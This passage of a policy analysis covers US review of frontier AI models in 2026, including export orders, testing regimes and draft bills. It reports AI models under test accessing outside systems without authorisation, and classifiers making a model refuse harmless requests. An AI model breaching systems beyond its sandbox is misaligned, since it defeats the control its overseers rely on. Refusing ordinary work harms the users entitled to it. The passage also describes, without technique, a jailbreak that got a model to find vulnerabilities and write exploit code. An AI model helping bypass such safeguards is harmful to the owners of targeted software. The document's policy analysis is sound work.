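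Justice Brennan objected that New York barely regulated junkyards and was using the inspections to look for evidence of crime. *Burger* is still good law, but the court read the exception narrowly in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). It struck down, by five votes to four, a city rule requiring hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because a hotel owner who refused could be arrested before any neutral person had considered the objection. The majority said the court had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that governments had regulated inns since the founding and that hotels warned of an inspection could falsify their registers.

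AI developers would be hard to fit into this group today, since most federal testing is voluntary and they have no long history of inspection. But a long history is not essential. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Supreme Court noted that requiring one would absurdly exclude new industries like nuclear power. A detailed licensing law for frontier models, based on evidence of serious danger, would strengthen the comparison.

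A testing agency may not need the exception. The tests take days or weeks and require the developer's help, so the agency would gain little from surprise. It could issue a subpoena and let the developer object before a judge. Surprise matters more when the agency is checking whether a company is hiding an unreported model or has secretly changed one after testing, but it could still ask a judge for a warrant.

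### Why so few cases reach judgment

Courts have decided only a handful of these disputes in seventy years. A company can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn an arbitrary agency decision, but Congress has closed off that route for many of these disputes. The Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing what belongs on the Munitions List, and the 2018 export law exempts most Commerce Department decisions from the ordinary procedure too. In Karn's case, Judge Richey thought reviewing individual classifications would "open the floodgates to litigation".

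These bars do not block constitutional claims, but the government often changes its position before a final ruling. It relaxed the encryption rules while three lawsuits were pending, dropped its case against *The Progressive*, and lifted the Damnjanovics' secrecy order after they sued. The owner usually gets most of what they wanted, but without a ruling that later owners could cite as precedent.

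Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, and the evidence may be classified. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court declined to consider classified evidence that the company's lawyers could not see, but still gave the government's judgement "substantial respect".

Companies have their own reasons to stay out of court. The Ninth Circuit cited software vendors' fear of criticising the officials who licensed their exports. The three people who challenged the encryption rules in court were two academics and an engineer, Karn. Karn's employer, Qualcomm, did not support his case, and his lawyers worked for free. A similar pattern may be emerging in AI, since another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the June 2026 order on 23 June.

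### What a testing statute would need

Suppose Congress required developers to submit every frontier model for testing before release, and let an agency delay release if the tests revealed a serious danger.

| Limit | What the statute would need | What remains open for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Criteria based on dangerous capabilities, a short deadline and quick court review | Whether releasing weights or offering a chatbot is protected speech |
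| Property | Clear terms on who may see and use trade secrets, and payment if officials break them | Whether permission to release a model is a benefit the government can exchange for secrets |
| Fair procedure | Notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply | How much notice an agency must give in an emergency |
| Inspection | A chance to object before a neutral decision-maker | Whether frontier AI is a closely regulated industry |

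The speech requirements are the least certain. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit scheme does not need all the *Freedman* safeguards, though it still needs definite standards and some court review. A capability test might qualify for this lighter treatment, but Congress would be safer including the full safeguards, at least for developers who publish their weights. The agency would get a fixed period for testing and would then have to persuade a judge to delay the release further. Officials would have to explain a classified danger to a court at short notice, and the judge might get it wrong. But without these safeguards, an agency could hold back a model indefinitely by not finishing the test.

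Congress would also need to give the agency explicit authority. In 2020 President Trump tried to ban dealings with TikTok under his emergency economic powers, but, as the Supreme Court recounted, federal courts blocked the ban because those powers did not cover it. The law Congress passed four years later did not rely on those powers.

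## Federal review of AI models in 2026

The federal government first used compulsion on AI developers in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, which also contains the CFIUS statute. Companies training the largest models, initially those that took more than 10^26 calculations, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the model weights and what their safety tests found. They did not have to let officials test their models or get approval before releasing them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

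In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models for testing before and after release. The institute's testing body, which the administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, continued the work after the order ended. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

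### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 brought the NSA into this arrangement. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models perform in cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models" and must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

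The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the government can have access for up to 30 days, and the developer can help choose which "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure companies, receive the model next. A rejected draft from May would have allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

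The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside it. The order also provided no new funding. The Congressional Research Service warned that holding sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order therefore does not promise that the government will not block a release, although some developers read it that way.

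### A framework nobody outside can read

A White House official said the agencies had finished the framework by their August deadline, but the administration did not publish it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The companies asked to continue A/B testing (comparing versions of a model) during development without government interference, and the White House agreed.

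On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it would decide whether a model was a national security risk, which agencies would decide, and how a developer could appeal. They argued that unpredictable restrictions might push customers towards Chinese models.

Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret. Attackers could use a published hacking benchmark to evaluate their own tools, and a developer could tune a model to score just below a published threshold. But officials could explain who decides, how long they may take and how to appeal without revealing the questions.

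The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although that choice determines which companies can use a powerful model first.

The framework reportedly excludes models with published weights. If so, it leaves out the models for which early review matters most.

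### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, while the agencies were still working on the framework. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks like hacking.

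Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that someone who got slightly past the safeguards would reach only harmless material, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told reporters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

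Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

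At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, whereas a new regulation normally has to go through public comment first.

The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to specific customers. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere, including in Anthropic's own offices.

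Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter explained how to apply for a licence and that the requirement was to last until further notice. The order was formally a licensing requirement rather than a ban, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and within hours it had turned both models off for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating them.

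### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government never set out its case in full. According to Rozenshtein, the most detailed version came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and it refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and he described the export order as a reluctant last resort.

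Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor. It spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, then reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit code, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

If those results are right, taking Fable 5 offline did not deny attackers any capability described in Amazon's report. Foreigners could get the same help from a Chinese model, much as foreign customers in the 1990s could buy encryption from non-American companies. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the outcome, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reported that the capabilities were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

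The comparison is a weaker answer to another worry officials may have had. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model, and only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from using those abilities. Testers got past the safeguards within three days of release, so an official could reasonably wonder what a more persistent attacker would find. That worry would justify demanding a quick repair. Whether it justified a worldwide licence requirement depends partly on whether Anthropic really refused to make the repair, which outsiders cannot judge without a record of the talks.

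Some observers suspected that the export order was retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the motive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

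The courts have since divided over the Pentagon's designation. In August a federal judge in California ruled that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, and the company has asked that court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Neither ruling establishes why the Commerce Department acted in June. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI restricted the release of its new model at the government's request, which suggests officials were worried about more than one company.

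### How the models returned

Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, became available again first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick had evaluated the "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This order makes sense if officials were more worried about who could use the model than about what it could do, because Anthropic knew who the Mythos customers were, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

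The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A columnist in *The Weekly Inference*, published by the law firm Steptoe, had already seen the model refuse bland questions about pharmaceutical patents, and found it "even touchier" after its return.

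According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, whose failure had led the department to act.

Anthropic also made four commitments:

1. Government testers would get expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's staff working alongside them.
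2. The company would investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government, and share new safeguards for independent testing.
3. It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
4. It would work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

No statute required any of this. But in his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Anthropic therefore had good reason to expect that the controls could return if it broke its promises.

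The episode also showed that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four criteria:

| Criterion | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or techniques |
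| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

Amazon's jailbreak would score low for capability gain, based on Anthropic's evidence. The draft would help developers decide how fast to respond, but it does not specify a score at which the government should take a model off the market. Disputes like the one in June could still arise even if both sides agreed on the score.

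Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, was glad the controls had ended but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that the same bureau that stopped Fable 5 had a permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which restricts exports for military intelligence purposes in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It also relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

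The first provision fits the order badly. The Harvard Law Review essay on the case found it odd that the department had cited a rule about a few countries to restrict every foreign national. It also noted that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. The second provision has no list of countries. Under either provision, the department had to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

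Technology can be exported without leaving the United States. If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague in her laboratory, the rules treat that as an export to India. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it happens only when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. The June letter covered both sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals in the United States.

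Rozenshtein distinguished three things the department might claim to control. The table gives the case for each and the difficulties that he and the Harvard Law Review essay identified.

| What the department controls | Why it might be an export | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They are the technology itself, and foreign employees may work with them directly | They stay on Anthropic's servers, so customers never receive them |
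| Dangerous answers | The rules cover "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items, such as hacking tools | The letter named the models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the model | A foreign company could train its own model on the answers | The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release |

The order makes sense only on the third theory, which is legally the weakest. The department's best argument rests on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that giving a foreigner a compiled program inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from the program to its source code. This response is strong because the department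 would have to explain why a laborious way of copying matters for AI models but not for other software.

The Commerce Department would also have to explain a change in its own practice. It had classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and export controls had not traditionally applied when foreigners used American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The vote suggests that the House thought existing law did not cover such use, although a court would give little weight to one chamber's later opinion of a 2018 law.

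The government might have had a stronger case if model weights had been on the Commerce Department's control list. The Biden administration had added them through its AI Diffusion Rule, but the department rescinded that rule in May 2025, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". A control on weights would still not have stopped ordinary customers from using Fable 5. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, and the company might have needed some of them to repair the safeguards.

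The President also has emergency economic powers, which the Treasury has used to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has exempted "informational materials" from those powers, and that category arguably includes a chatbot's answers.

Reddie attributes the difficulty to laws that Congress wrote to control items rather than capabilities. When someone abroad uses a model on an American server, the user gains access to its capabilities, but the technology stays in the United States.

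### The customer that sued

Anthropic called the order disproportionate but did not challenge it in court. One of its customers did: Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that had built its drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

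Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 export law and the emergency powers statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. These were serious arguments, but no court ruled on them. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The encryption lawsuits had also ended without a final ruling after the government relaxed its rules.

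As a result, the Commerce Department can send another such letter even though it never had to defend the first. The next company to receive one will know it can sue, but it may also notice that Anthropic got its models back in 18 days by negotiating.

### Requests without orders

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved customers. It did so after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. Steptoe's column says there were about 20 organisations on a secret list that no one could apply to join. OpenAI complied but wrote that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

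OpenAI was apparently free to refuse. But its main competitor's best models had been offline for two weeks, and OpenAI could not rule out receiving a similar letter if it refused. An informal request is harder to challenge than an order because, if the company agrees, a court has no decision to review. Customers outside the approved group had even less recourse, since they could not find out why others had been chosen.

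In September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed Politico's account. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

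Anthropic appeared to go along with the request. It made Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of American organisations, and not to the British institute, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch in June. The official's reason is sensible if a new model can find flaws in American networks that defenders have not yet fixed. But withholding the model gives the British institute, which Bloomberg describes as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, less time to find faults that American testers miss.

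### The September accord

The next step was a two-page accord with the industry, which the President and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed on 29 September. Vice President Vance presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

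*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed developers of frontier models should have four layers of control. Internal controls would monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and use. An internal team and an independent outside auditor would each check that those controls worked. A committee of independent board members would receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixed any problems.

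The controls are also meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation.

The accord created no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Its auditors report to the company's own board, whereas a third-party monitor under a CFIUS agreement reports to the government, which can fine the company for a breach. Reporting to the board may be enough to catch honest mistakes, but it is less likely to help when the board itself wants to release a model quickly.

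A White House task force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the work. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force has commissioned a study of three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

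The accord set no dates, so the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post reports that the companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

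Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also have little to audit against at first, because the companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due.

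## Which parts of the three regimes suit AI testing

Six AI companies have agreed to hire auditors who will report to the companies' own boards, and no official gained the power to stop a release based on the auditors' findings. Congress could create that power by borrowing from patent secrecy, encryption review and CFIUS agreements, but parts of each would fail badly if applied to AI models.

Halden, an invented American developer with no foreign investors, plans to release a new model in five weeks. In Halden's tests with the safeguards off, the model found unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote working code to exploit them. The company will sell access over the internet, behind filters that block hacking requests, and will retrain the model every few weeks. It will also publish the weights of a smaller version trained on the large model's answers. Halden's engineers, some of them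 foreign nationals, have used the large model in their own work for two months.

Halden is not applying for a patent or selling a stake, so assume that Congress has made the planned release itself the trigger.

### A secrecy-style order

Under a design copied from the Invention Secrecy Act, Halden would send the Commerce Department a written description of the model and its test results. Commerce would pass these to the defence agencies, and nobody in government would run the model. If one agency concluded that release would harm national security, Commerce would have to issue an order. The order would bar Halden, for a year at a time, from releasing the model or describing its abilities to anyone who did not already know about them.

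Reviewers can judge most inventions from the description in a patent application, but Halden cannot describe its model that fully, because it knows only how the model responded to what its testers happened to try. A careful developer would also submit a more alarming file than a careless one, so it would be more likely to receive an order.

The agencies could run the model themselves, but the remedy would still suit AI badly. The software companies whose products the model can break into need it most urgently, but Halden could not tell them about it without a permit.

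Compensation would work differently too. Inventors under secrecy orders often fail to prove a loss because they have no sales, but Halden could use the revenue from its previous model to claim for every month of delay. The risk of a large claim would discourage frivolous orders and possibly some necessary ones.

Two features of patent secrecy orders are worth keeping for AI testing. The government can issue an order before publication, which matters because an order cannot contain model weights once they are published. An order also extends to related patent applications, and a similar rule could cover Halden's smaller version even if officials had examined only the large one.

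### A technical review with a 30-day clock

A testing process copied from the encryption rules would give Halden a date to plan around. The company would file a request with a technical questionnaire, as an encryption exporter does. It would give testers from CAISI and the NSA access to the model, with the safeguards on and off, and lend them engineers who know how to run it. After 30 days, Halden could release the model unless officials had told it not to.

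Officials could ban Halden's model, but as with encryption products, they could also clear it for general sale or limit it at first to certain buyers, such as customers whose identity Halden has checked.

Thirty days may be enough to read a cipher's specification, but it is tight for testing a model. Suppose five developers each release six major models a year and every test takes the full 30 days. The government would then need 900 days of testing a year, so it would have to run two or three tests at once. A team that can run only one at a time would finish about 12 of the 30 models.

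What happens to the other 18 depends on the law. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but would let a developer ship if CAISI did not finish in time. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that this requirement would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Halden might even gain by answering the testers' questions slowly, because the delay could let it ship before the evaluation was finished.

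The encryption rules let officials pause the deadline for an unfinished review, but they don't limit how long the pause can last. A better rule would allow one short extension if officials can name the test they have not finished. After that, they would have to persuade a judge to allow more time, which would also help the law survive a First Amendment challenge.

Updates are a bigger problem. Encryption companies can patch a cleared product without another review, but retraining could make Halden's model better at hacking without any change an official could spot in its specification. Giving the model new tools, such as the ability to run code for hours, could do the same without changing its weights.

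Halden would always be under review if every update restarted the 30 days, but if none did, customers would soon be using a model that nobody in government had tested. Halden could instead run a fixed set of tests on each update and report the results, with a full review only if the results crossed a set threshold. Officials would need to repeat some of those tests themselves, because Halden would be testing its own model.

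Even a finished review should not be final, because testers can miss a jailbreak, as they reportedly did with Fable 5.

### A negotiated agreement with a monitor

Under a design copied from CFIUS, officials would clear the model with conditions. Halden would nominate an outside firm as monitor, the government would approve the choice, and Halden would pay the firm. The monitor would see test results for each update, records of blocked requests and the arrangements for protecting the weights.

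Officials could tailor the conditions to the model. They might require Halden to sell only to vetted security teams for the first two months and to report serious jailbreaks within a day. They could also reserve the power to suspend the service, as TikTok's draft agreement would have allowed, and fine Halden for breaches.

If negotiations moved at the average pace of CFIUS cases that closed during investigation in 2025, Halden would miss its launch date by about seven weeks. A company with a launch date also has a reason to sign terms it may not be able to meet. If the terms stayed confidential, as CFIUS terms do, a rival with an equally capable model could get an easier deal without Halden knowing.

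Inspections might be less of a problem than for CFIUS, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and officials could visit each one often. But officials would still have to trust the company between visits, which they were unwilling to do with ByteDance. Halden has no foreign parent, but it has a commercial motive to play down bad results, and a monitor is better at catching carelessness than deliberate concealment.

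### The three designs compared

| Question | Secrecy-style order | 30-day technical review | Agreement with a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Notice of a planned release | A request for clearance before release | A finding that the model needs conditions |
| Who reviews? | Defence agencies, from documents | CAISI and the NSA, by running the model | Officials, then a monitor the developer pays |
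| By what standard? | Release would harm national security | Set categories of capability and safeguards | The terms deal with the risk, and officials can check them |
| What can the reviewer order? | Silence and no release | Clearance, limits on customers, or a licence requirement | Any agreed term, including staged release and suspension |
| How long does it take? | No deadline for a decision, then renewable one-year orders | 30 days, plus any holds | Months to negotiate, then usually no end date |
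| What recourse and compensation? | Appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and payment for proven losses | Appeal within the department, no payment | Refusal to sign, or a request to reconsider a fine, with no payment |

Congress could combine a timed review with an agreement, roughly as CFIUS already does. Officials could use the review to decide whether a model needs conditions, and the agreement to keep checking the model after release.

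### Published weights and internal use

Halden's smaller model is harder to deal with than the large one because Halden cannot withdraw it once its weights are online, and a monitor then has no customers or filters to watch. The encryption rules are lenient towards published source code, but a testing law should demand more evidence before a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights than before a hosted release.

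Users can train the safeguards out of published weights, so testers should also do this first and judge the model by what it can do afterwards. Officials would then have little choice but to allow publication or forbid it. A mistake either way would be serious, and a developer's free-speech argument is strongest when the decision is about publication.

None of the older regimes would normally have brought Halden's model to the government's attention during the two months its engineers were using it internally. The export rules might have applied to the foreign engineers if the weights had been on a control list, but not to their American colleagues.

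A model can do harm before its release if someone steals the weights or the model acts outside its test environment. AI agents breached outside systems during testing, including government websites, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

The Atomic Energy Act's duty to report nuclear inventions is a better precedent because it does not depend on a sale or a patent application. Halden could similarly be required to report a model as soon as its own tests showed that the model had strong hacking ability. But a developer could postpone the duty by postponing the tests, so the law would also have to require them by a set point, such as before most employees get access to the model.

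### Who would run the tests

Hacking is one of the easier abilities to test, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. But Khan points out that testers have no agreed way to measure loss of control over a model or how much AI is speeding up its own development. The government has classified intelligence and secure computers, but it lacks the developers' staff and their latest methods. Borrowing both from Halden would make the government dependent on the company it is testing.

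Private firms could do the testing, but the developers would be their customers. CFIUS monitors have the same conflict of interest, and competition could make it worse if developers could choose the cheapest or most lenient firm. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, with so few, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry.

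The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, run the tests, while federal agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and cybersecurity staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. The proposal handles the conflict of interest well, at least for cyber tests. But the Pentagon would choose the centres, and a developer in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic has been since February, might not regard them as neutral.

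### What the FRONTIER Act borrows

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the most detailed bill before Congress, combines a CFIUS-style monitor with emergency orders. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

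The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so a company that learned to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power would fall outside the law.

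Each of these very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation. The organisation would resemble a CFIUS monitor, but it would need a licence from the Commerce Department, for which it would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report that. Its work would cover the developer's internal use of models as well as releases.

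These rules handle updates and internal use better than any of the older regimes. But the bill does not require the government or anyone else outside the company to test a model before release. Halden could publish its own risk assessment and launch the same day, months before the verifier's next regular report.

If the Secretary of Commerce thought Halden's model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, he could stop or restrict it with a provisional order. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would normally have to warn Halden first and give it a chance to fix the problem.

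The provisional order would last at most 45 days. Halden would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. Halden could see all the information behind the order, and the department would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it, with a new written finding each time. This would be considerably better than the vague, open-ended letter Anthropic received in June.

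Access to a court is the weak part. Halden could not challenge the provisional order until a final one replaced it, except by claiming that the law itself is unconstitutional. It could therefore be off the market for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence, more than twice as long as Anthropic's models were offline.

Like a secrecy order, an emergency order would extend to related models. It would cover modified versions of the named model and any model that Halden later trained largely on its answers. Halden had already trained its smaller version, so the order would cover that version only if officials remembered to name it.

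The bill also makes these orders the government's only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent some orders like the one in June, but perhaps not the June order itself, because the Commerce Department cited the danger of foreign military intelligence use and could argue that this was a different ground.

### Anthropic's draft and a proposed agency

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse releases that failed a test, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and the requirement that the risk be imminent.

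Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not block a model on its own. It would have to petition a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model on the market.

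The draft takes the paid monitor from CFIUS but drops the government's power to reject one. Evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim also finds that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act, for example with rules on developers' security and on models that escape containment.

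Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the role of the court. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse", though the bar for using that power must not be so high that officials never use it. Mowshowitz replies that the harm from a frontier model may be irreversible, so officials should take the model down first and argue in court soon afterwards. He adds that under workplace safety law, which Cimino had cited as a template, a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

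Both men have a point, and the right answer depends on how the developer releases the model. If officials wrongly block Halden's hosted model, the company loses revenue and defenders lose a tool for a few weeks. If they wrongly allow it, Halden can still switch it off, although attackers keep whatever they have found. Nobody can switch off the published version, so the case for blocking before a judge rules is much stronger for published weights.

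In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the national security analyst Martijn Rasser (2026) instead proposes that Congress create a permanent AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, proper funding and protections against industry influence. He also wants the agency and US allies to work towards recognising each other's reviews. Critics would expect developers or politicians to capture such an agency. Rasser answers that the June order already followed from one company's unvalidated claim about another's product. That is a good argument for having a procedure, but an agency might still give in to the same pressures.

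A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would make developers put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment.

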